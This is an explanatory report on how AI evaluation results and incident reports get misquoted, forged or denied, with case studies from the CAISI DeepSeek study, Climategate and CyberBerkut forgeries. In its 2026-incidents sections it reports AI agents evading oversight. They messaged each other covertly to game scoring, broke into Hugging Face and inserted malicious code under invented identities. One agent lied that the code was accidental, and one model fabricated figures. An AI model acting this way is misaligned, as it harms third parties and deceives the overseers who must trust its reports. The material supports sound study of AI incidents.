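The most disputed government evaluation so far is CAISI's study of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists the main results. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in its work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, it complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party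 narratives as the American models.

In the same announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's report was more careful and, according to MeriTalk, said that including certain models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. The scores below, which CAISI reprinted in a later evaluation, show how much the results depend on the test.

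| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 86.2% |

DeepSeek was far behind in hacking, about level in general knowledge, and ahead of Opus 4 in mathematics. FDD, a Washington think tank that wanted tighter export controls, read the same study as evidence of DeepSeek's "dramatic progress" in its brief *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025). Lutnick had more reason to stress the American lead, since he was praising his own department's work. Neither FDD nor Lutnick invented anything, but Lutnick's summary is hard to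 reconcile with the last three rows.

Researchers who work on open models, which anyone can download, objected strongly. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the study "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of his complaints are sound. CAISI used private tests that outsiders could not repeat, and it looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. He was also right that the study contained no evidence of spyware in DeepSeek's models, but CAISI had not claimed to find any.

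Hartford's other criticisms were wrong. He wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open model, but CAISI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and found it at least as resistant to planted instructions as any of DeepSeek's. He said that the study blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, and running the model at home, but *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested copies it ran itself. He also said that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison, although *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) describes one. A better criticism is that the announcement says DeepSeek costs more than "comparable U.S. models", when the 35% figure came from a single model, which *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*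 (Axios, 2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini.

Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, but DeepSeek had released an experimental version of it only the day before.

Web searches in December 2026 found no official Chinese reply to the study. The two closest statements were about other matters, so presenting either as China's answer to CAISI would be another misrepresentation. In February 2025, months before the study, a foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "overstretching national security concepts" when asked about DeepSeek, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025). In September 2026, another spokesperson rejected American claims that Chinese developers were copying American models, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported.

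The argument resumed in May 2026, over the eight-month lag that CAISI had reported for DeepSeek V4. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three of the nine tests produced most of the gap. One was private. CAISI had run another only in part and estimated the rest, and it had scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. This objection is stronger than Hartford's, because the three tests carried half the total weight. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and two of the disputed tests were the only ones in their subjects, while the third was one of two. But CAISI had disclosed all of this, and had chosen its tests before seeing the results. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which would be an odd finding to publish in a report meant to discredit V4.

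None of these responses looks deceptive. Hartford wrote under his own name, labelled his conclusions as opinion and disclosed that he makes uncensored models, so his errors are misinformation at worst. Brand and Lambert told readers that they disagree with each other about how far behind open models are.

### Writing results that are harder to misquote

Evaluators cannot prevent misquotation, but they can make it harder. The simplest way is to give the range before the single number. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reporting a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes before its best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. If a result depends on an assumption, the same sentence should state it. For example, "11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure" is harder to misuse than "11.3 hours" with a note further down.

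Ratios should be reported with the underlying rates. "Four times as many" misleading answers could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, and NIST's announcement doesn't give the rates. The 94% and 8% in the same list are much harder to exaggerate. Evaluators should probably also use "significant" only in its statistical sense, and write "much" or "far" when they mean size.

It also helps to state what a result does not show, next to the result. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, CAISI reported that the model seemed more resistant to attack than similar ones. In the next point, CAISI stated that the tests covered only attacks made through prompts, and that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. CAISI's DeepSeek study also included disclaimers, but NIST's announcement led with Lutnick's summary and left them out.

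An evaluator can test a draft by reading each sentence as if it were the only one a newspaper would print. "We found no significant increase in risk" fails this test. IARC could have written that living with a smoker raised the risk of lung cancer by an estimated 16%, that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 7% fall to a 44% rise, and that earlier studies also pointed to an increase. Even if a newspaper had printed only the first part of that sentence, readers would have seen the estimated increase.

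## Stolen, selected and altered documents

Stolen emails and drafts give a disinformation campaign more to misuse than published reports do, because evaluators write them for colleagues, without the warnings they can add for strangers. Campaigns that use stolen documents have followed a similar course in several fields. The attackers break into an account or a server, sometimes by tricking a person into giving up a password. They pick out the documents that look worst and may alter a few. They then release the files through a front, such as a group of supposed activist hackers, and journalists report the contents. The victim may be able to prove that a document is false only by disclosing the genuine one, which may be confidential.

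### The climate emails

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia compiles one of the main records of global temperature. In November 2009 someone copied more than 1,000 of its emails and 3,000 other documents, apparently from a back-up server. On 17 November, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, an anonymous person offered readers of The Air Vent, a blog sceptical of climate change, "a random selection of correspondence, code, and documents". Newspapers around the world reported the story within days, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010).

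Nobody has shown that the thief altered anything. Most of the emails dealt with routine matters such as data analysis and conferences, and the argument was about a few, mainly to or from CRU's director, Phil Jones. In the best known, from 1999, Jones wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which fall after about 1960 while thermometers show warming. Jones had left the later tree-ring estimates off a graph and continued the line with thermometer readings. Many readers mistook his words for an admission that the world was cooling.

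The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that "trick" was a colloquial term and that the evidence did not point to a systematic attempt to mislead. The university had also appointed Sir Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, to lead the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review. The review reported in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt.

Both inquiries also found faults. The committee criticised CRU's "blunt refusal" to share data and found signs that the university had supported a culture of resisting freedom of information requests. It thought that publishing the data and computer code would have avoided many of the problems. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Russell found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". He also judged the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not clearly explained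 how he built it. The theft was a crime and the popular reading of the emails was wrong, but the public did learn something true from them. Leaked papers about a chemical weapons inspection at Douma, in Syria, later raised a similar difficulty.

In *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford argued that the inquiries were rushed and not independent enough, and that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest which of its own papers a scientific panel should examine. Montford had written a book attacking the research, but the complaint about who chose the papers deserves an answer. According to Live Science's *UK Report*, the Commons committee still had "some reservations" about the university's inquiries in January 2011, though it recommended moving on.

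### Who lost trust

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists had fallen significantly. In an earlier working paper with the same title, the researchers concluded that the emails had contributed to the fall. But the loss of trust in scientists seemed to be mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming.

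Conservatives and individualists were already more doubtful about climate change than other Americans, so the emails probably strengthened existing doubts more than they created new ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two surveys were more than a year apart, and other events in between, including a deep recession, could also have changed opinion.

Television weather presenters reacted similarly. *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* reports that presenters who had followed the story gave climate scientists an average trust rating of 2.8, compared with 3.2 among those who had not. Political ideology predicted whether the story had a negative effect on a presenter, but professional certification did not. Presenters who already distrusted climate scientists may have been more likely to follow the story, which would explain part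 of the gap.

A leak about an AI evaluator could do damage while barely changing average opinion, if it persuaded the few officials and executives who already dislike the evaluator to cut off its funding or access.

### Athletes' records and vaccine emails

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) keeps athletes' records in a database called ADAMS. Before and during the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro, attackers sent deceptive emails to WADA and Olympic officials and obtained a password to an account created for the Games. They used it several times between 25 August and 12 September, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA details response to Fancy Bears' hacking*, and began publishing athletes' data the next day. WADA (2016) blamed a Russian espionage group known as Fancy Bear. The hackers called themselves "an international hack team" that stood for "fair play and clean sport", according to Sophos,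 a security company.

The files included therapeutic use exemptions, which permit an athlete to take a prohibited substance for a medical condition. According to SecurityWeek, the hackers called the athletes "doping addicts". That label was misleading even where the record was accurate, because an athlete with an exemption has followed the rules.

WADA at first confirmed that the files were genuine. On 5 October, with about 90% of the forensic analysis done, it announced that not all the data in the hackers' PDFs "accurately reflects ADAMS data", and asked athletes to report any errors. TNT Sports ran a Reuters report on this under a headline saying that the hackers "have changed data". WADA itself had reported only a mismatch, without saying which records were wrong or why. The hackers may have edited the records or made mistakes when they compiled the PDFs.

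The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, had a similar problem with the word "manipulated". Hackers stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna Covid vaccines in late 2020. The Italian security firm Yarix announced on 11 January 2021 that it had found some of them on the dark web, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. Four days later EMA said that the perpetrators had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed* pointed out that EMA did not explain what they had changed. Readers could easily have thought that the perpetrators had made up sentences.

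EMA narrowed its account in a later update. It said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected messages from different people, combined screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles.

Leaked emails can mislead people even when every email is real. If one official writes that a test result looks worrying, and a colleague later replies that the manufacturer has explained it, someone could leave out the reply, place the first email next to an unrelated complaint about deadlines, and add the headline "Regulators knew". EMA was entitled to call that manipulation. But a reader who matched a leaked email to a real one might have concluded that EMA was lying, and EMA could have avoided that risk by giving the detailed account first.

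### Ten extra articles

The clearest evidence of altered text is in Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017). Citizen Lab is a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on journalists and campaigners. On 7 October 2016 David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later some of his documents appeared on the blog of CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian activist hackers.

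Several of the documents showed no sign of tampering, but someone had altered Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty, and CyberBerkut's version listed 24. The ten extra articles were mainly about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin, and the forger repeatedly inserted the work of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader. The forger also removed references to Radio Liberty, so that one broadcaster's project looked like a secret scheme to pay journalists across the Russian media.

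Almost all of the added articles were real, and a reporter who looked them up would have found them, but the claim that Satter's project had paid for them was false. The forger changed dates to make room for them and deleted a note about a Radio Liberty translator, which would have contradicted the new story. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, then cited the document as evidence of more than 20 reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle, and quoted people who said that the CIA was trying to start a revolution.

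CyberBerkut had published altered documents before, in November 2015, from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker. Someone had added Navalny's anti-corruption foundation to a budget and a list of proposed grants, but had put a sum of money in the approval date column. Elsewhere the forger added several news sites but left in the "an" that had stood before a single one. Citizen Lab found overlaps with earlier operations that others had attributed to Russia, but could not tie the Satter case to a particular Russian agency.

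### How the alterations came to light

| Release | What changed | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Climatic Research Unit, 2009 | No proven alteration | Inquiries read the emails in context |
| Open Society Foundations, 2015 | Names added to budget and strategy documents | Another website later released unaltered copies |
| WADA, 2016 | Some data did not match the database | WADA checked its own records, but gave no details |
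| David Satter, 2016 | Articles added, Radio Liberty removed, dates changed | Satter gave Citizen Lab the original |
| EMA, 2021 | Authentic emails combined and given new titles | EMA examined the published files |

Outsiders could compare versions line by line only in the two CyberBerkut cases. In the Open Society case, this was largely luck, because DC Leaks, a site that published stolen documents, released the same files without the changes, and *Foreign Policy* magazine noticed the differences. The misplaced sum and the stray "an" alone would have been weak evidence, since real budgets also contain mistakes. CyberBerkut had posted Satter's report as screenshots, which do not carry the original file's metadata, such as the time of its last edit.

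Satter could hand over the original report because it was his own. Other victims may be unwilling or forbidden to release a sensitive file. Citizen Lab also points out that the person a forgery harms is often not the person whose files the hackers stole. Navalny could deny taking the money, but without a copy of Satter's report he had no way to show which lines someone had added.

A company may need an AI evaluator's help to disprove a forgery inserted into the evaluator's stolen documents. If someone stole METR's notes on an OpenAI model and inserted a damaging result about Anthropic, Anthropic would need METR's help to disprove it, but METR might have promised OpenAI never to release the notes. An evaluator can prepare for this by using a cryptographic commitment to fix a document's content, but it must do so before the theft.

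A quick warning may slow press coverage in the meantime. When hackers released documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign shortly before the French presidential vote in 2017, the campaign said almost immediately that some were fake. The French electoral authority advised the media not to pass the documents on. Citizen Lab thought the campaign's statement might have made journalists less eager to report what they found. But a victim who says only that some documents are fake also casts doubt on the true ones. Macron's staff later added to the confusion by claiming that the campaign had planted fakes itself to waste the hackers' time.

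### The Claude Mythos drafts

In March 2026, a genuine leaked document about an AI model appeared to move share prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left the document, a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, where anyone could find it without hacking. The draft called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

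The system Anthropic used to run its blog made files public unless someone marked them private. This left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, as Nolan explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Anthropic blamed human error.

Nolan's first article appeared late on Thursday, 26 March. Cybersecurity shares fell the next day, and Bloomberg attributed the drop to the article, according to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks*. Nolan wrote in April that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other companies had lost between 5% and 11%. Investors worried that better AI models would reduce demand for the companies' products. They had already worried about this in February, when Anthropic launched a security tool, so the leak was probably not the only reason for the fall.

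The episode is only a rough guide to what a forgery could do. Two outside security researchers had examined the files, and Anthropic had confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model that it considered "a step change". A forged draft would have failed if the reporter had asked the company about it and the company had answered promptly. But a forgery that began on social media could have reached traders before anyone checked it.

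The draft also shows how hard it can be to judge a document by its appearance. It used two names, Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model. A sceptical reader could have taken this for a forger's mistake, but it was more likely there because the text was unfinished. Less than a week later, an image of a supposed Claude blog post about the Claude Code leak was circulating on X. Readers had just seen a real unpublished post from the same company, which may have made the image easier to believe.

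### What a thief could find at an evaluator

METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, an attacker in March found a web application that a METR researcher was running on a personal cloud server, where a fault had disabled the login without warning. The attacker got the application's AI agent to reveal its access key and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. The developer of the models had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. Staff were also used to heavy traffic and strange errors because METR's own tests use so much computing. The key gave access only to models that were already public.

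In May, after a tip-off, METR watched attackers probe its public systems, using AI agents for much of the work. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished evaluation data accessible through the website where it publishes transcripts. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw.

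After investigating with outside security consultants, METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. Neither incident looks like an attempt at disinformation. But in May the attackers could have accessed the sensitive outputs, and a thief with other aims might have looked for them.

METR sorts its data into four groups, from least to most sensitive:

- published results and transcripts
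- unpublished results about public models
- results and outputs from private models, including reasoning that the developer hides from ordinary users
- confidential company information, such as how a model works, when it will be released and what has gone wrong inside the company

The last two groups would be the most useful for a tainted leak, because few outsiders could check an altered version. Evaluators may also be easier targets than the companies they test. METR holds secrets from several competing companies and has only recently hired a security lead. Unpublished results are most useful to a thief just before release, such as during the eighteen days before AISI announced its Zero Energy results.

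A leaked draft can damage an evaluator even if nobody has altered it, because evaluators may change their minds before they publish. Suppose that an early draft of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had given only the highest time horizon, the one that counted cheating as success. If someone had leaked that draft after the report came out, METR would have looked as if it had buried an alarming result. It could not have called the draft a fake, and would have had to explain its scoring rules to people who had already heard claims of a cover-up.

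Correspondence with the companies carries a similar risk. Before METR published its account of the two incidents, it showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their comments. Leaked emails asking for those changes could have looked like censorship. METR mentioned the changes at the end of the post, so a leak would have revealed much less.

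## False incident reports and the denial of real ones

Outsiders can sometimes repeat a test, but an AI incident happens once, often on computers only one company can inspect. People who were not there have to rely on whoever reports it, which makes it easy to invent an incident or deny a real one.

### Who can report an incident, and who checks

Four of the channels for reporting AI incidents differ in who may use them and in how much anyone verifies.

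| Channel | Who may report | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must, and anyone may | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide the models or systems | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | Usually nothing |
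| AI Incident Database | Anyone | The database's editors, mostly using press reports | Every accepted entry |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's employees | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | The cases OpenAI discloses |

SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If someone's life is in immediate danger, developers have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the reporting portal, which members of the public can also use. A report needs little more than a date, a short description and a reason the incident qualifies.

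The law's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts these reports from California's public records act. Someone could therefore report an invented incident and truthfully tell a journalist that the state had received the report. The journalist would have no right to find out what the reviewers thought of it or whether anyone had read it.

The law also misses some real incidents. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents that occur outside evaluations, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Anyone wanting to play down the attack could quote the official as if he had said that nothing serious happened.

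The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can enforce such duties from 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Other rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the first of these rules will not apply until December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The duty to report incidents falls on companies, but members of the public can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act.

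Specialists disagree about how far that duty reaches. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required the report OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be. The absence of an official report is therefore weak evidence that no incident occurred.

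The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is much more open. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether it qualifies. The database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm involving an AI system. The editors can check that a newspaper made the allegation, but they cannot inspect a company's servers to see whether it is true.

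OpenAI announced its own framework on 16 September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case, which OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. Employees who think the reviewers have wrongly kept a case private can appeal to OpenAI's senior leaders.

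None of these channels can easily be both open and reliable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats whether reporters are anonymous as one of seven basic design choices. Anonymity protects both employees who might otherwise lose their jobs and people who submit false reports.

### The vaccine database and the Incredible Hulk

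The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows how people misuse an open database. Two federal health agencies have run it since 1990, and anyone can report any health problem that followed a vaccination. In the early 2000s Jim Laidler, an American doctor, reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the system accepted the report. Laidler later wrote that a staff member had asked his permission to delete it. He agreed, but said the entry would have stayed in the database if he had refused.

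Few people would believe the Hulk report, but ordinary entries mislead more people because the events they describe usually did happen. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told his viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after Covid vaccinations in the United States, a number that came from VAERS. But the rules required providers to report any death after a Covid vaccination, whatever the cause. About 0.9% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so in any group of 100 million, roughly 17,000 will die in a given week, whether or not they have just been vaccinated. A count of deaths after vaccination means little without that background rate for comparison.

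Closing the database to the public would risk missing real harms. In April 2021, US regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to investigate six reports of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million recipients, and the link between the vaccine and the clots turned out to be real.

People already quote AI incident counts in a similar way. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* said that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% on the year before. AI may have become more dangerous that year, but more people were also using it, and more journalists were looking for stories about it. Chatbots have more than a billion users, so almost any misfortune will happen to some of them, by coincidence, soon after they talk to one. California's yearly summaries should be somewhat safer to quote, because the law limits them to incidents that the office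 has reviewed, though the office could review a report without establishing that it is true.

### Machine-written bug reports

False reports can also do damage by taking up reviewers' time. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program used by billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's submissions looked like AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all submissions had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to three hours. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026.

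Most of these people probably wanted the money, so ending the rewards removed their reason for writing. Someone who wanted to overwhelm an incident office would not need a reward. A language model could write 100 false reports in minutes. If three reviewers each spent an hour on every report, they would spend 300 hours in total, or about eight weeks of one person's work.

California's office could protect itself by not reading the public's reports, which the law allows, but it would then miss any genuine ones. SB 53 partly addresses this by giving certain employees of AI developers a separate way to report dangers. Rejecting every report written with AI help would not work either. In autumn 2025, Stenberg praised the researcher Joshua Rogers, whose AI tools had found dozens of real bugs in curl.

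### Runaway drones and robots

The best-known false story about an AI system turning on people came from a credible source. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack. When the operator held it back, it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

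The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary, and the story spread worldwide in early June. Some headlines left out that the drone was simulated. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

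Nobody seems to have meant to deceive anyone, so this was misinformation rather than disinformation, but it would still be a useful model for a forger. The account came from a named officer and described a problem that AI researchers take seriously. Only the Air Force could say whether the test had happened, and people who distrust the military could easily take its denial for a cover-up.

The Moltbook screenshots of early 2026 lacked such a source, but most of them came from a real website full of real AI agents. Video makers have since invented entire events. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) examined a series of clips in which a white humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown runs through a city with the police behind it. Many have captions like those on television news, and some imitate helicopter footage. One caption on X read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." The makers had generated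 the clips with AI, as some of the lettering showed. One shop was called "Policeice", and the road in another clip had "ARECN" painted on it, with the R upside down.

In one video the robot also knocks over a popcorn cart and scores a football goal. Some posts carried the hashtag #AIVideo. The makers probably wanted views rather than a change in the law, but anyone could copy a clip, remove the hashtag and the comic scenes, and present it as evidence of a real accident.

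### The incidents of 2026

One real incident occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack without help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the source. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that should not have had internet access.

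AISI then discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed all 122 runs. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

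The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that when a GitHub user spotted the malicious code, the agent rewrote its change history and claimed it had included the code by accident. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards, and it stressed that the agents had not escaped from their test environment. A headline calling this incident an AI "escape" would therefore have been wrong, though the term would have been accurate for OpenAI's incident.

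More cases came out in the autumn. OpenAI published six with its framework, including one in which a model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated for itself and confirmed, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that OpenAI's agents had edited its sites without authorisation.

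### "Marketing" and "psy-op"

Some writers suspected from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating. In *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, Wilkins (2026) accused the company of using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion. He cited Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Thickstun described the company's approach as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is".

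Companies have a motive to make their products sound powerful, but that doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, since a true story can also be good publicity. Wilkins was writing a month before any outside investigators had reported, and he acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether the story would hold up. The theory doesn't easily explain some later events. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has no model to sell, and its report embarrassed AISI itself.

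OpenAI also kept quiet about at least one incident. Its agents took over a German wiki in May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew for weeks without saying so. A company that wanted rogue-AI stories as advertising would have had little reason to hide one. The delay is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI discloses everything, but that is almost the opposite of accusing it of seeking publicity.

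An article published on 5 August by Health Impact News (2026), an alternative-health website, went much further. It asked readers whether they were ready for the "rogue AI" psy-op, meaning a psychological operation to manipulate the public. It described the disclosures as advertising and predicted that a staged AI disaster would kill people or cause huge financial losses before the end of the year. It claimed that the real purpose of the resulting rules would be to control the public.

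The article offers no evidence of staging, and its prediction would be very hard to disprove. If a real AI accident had killed someone that autumn, readers could have taken it for the false flag they had been told to expect. Nothing suggests that the writer was hiding a sponsor or disbelieved the claim, so this is probably misinformation too. A hostile campaign could still use the article, because it gives people a reason to dismiss an incident before it happens.

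Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI partly agreed, and blamed both its own missing controls and the unexpectedly fast progress of its models. A person can hold the experts' view and still fully accept that the attacks took place.

### What METR's investigation settled

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the outside investigation and published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700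 later took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Their recorded reasoning showed that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

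A hoax is very unlikely. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, which would have exposed a crude forgery. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's own published timeline of the intrusion on when the agents lost access. To stage the attack, OpenAI would have needed either the victim's help or a huge set of false records that matched the victim's.

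METR left other questions open because OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended and how well the company responded. It also excluded the earlier message boards, which agents had been using since May. METR did not check OpenAI's report, which came out on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

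The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their data. They could request more, and they twice returned to the company to examine larger sets, but they could not search its systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said this had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording and redactions.

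A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That criticism is fair. It concerns what OpenAI did before and after the attack, which METR never claimed to have examined, and does not support the idea that the attack was invented.

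### The liar's dividend

Each exposed fake makes real reports a little easier to dismiss. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". A company whose model had caused an accident could try to exploit this by reminding people of the false story about a drone killing someone, and suggesting that the latest report was also false.

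In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from either a written report or a video. The researchers then showed them different invented responses from the politician and asked how much they supported him or her.

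Some of the politician's responses to the scandal falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. Another called on supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician across party lines and worked better than apologising or staying silent, but only when the scandal was reported in writing. When participants had seen it on video, claiming that it was fake made little difference. The false denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media in either case.

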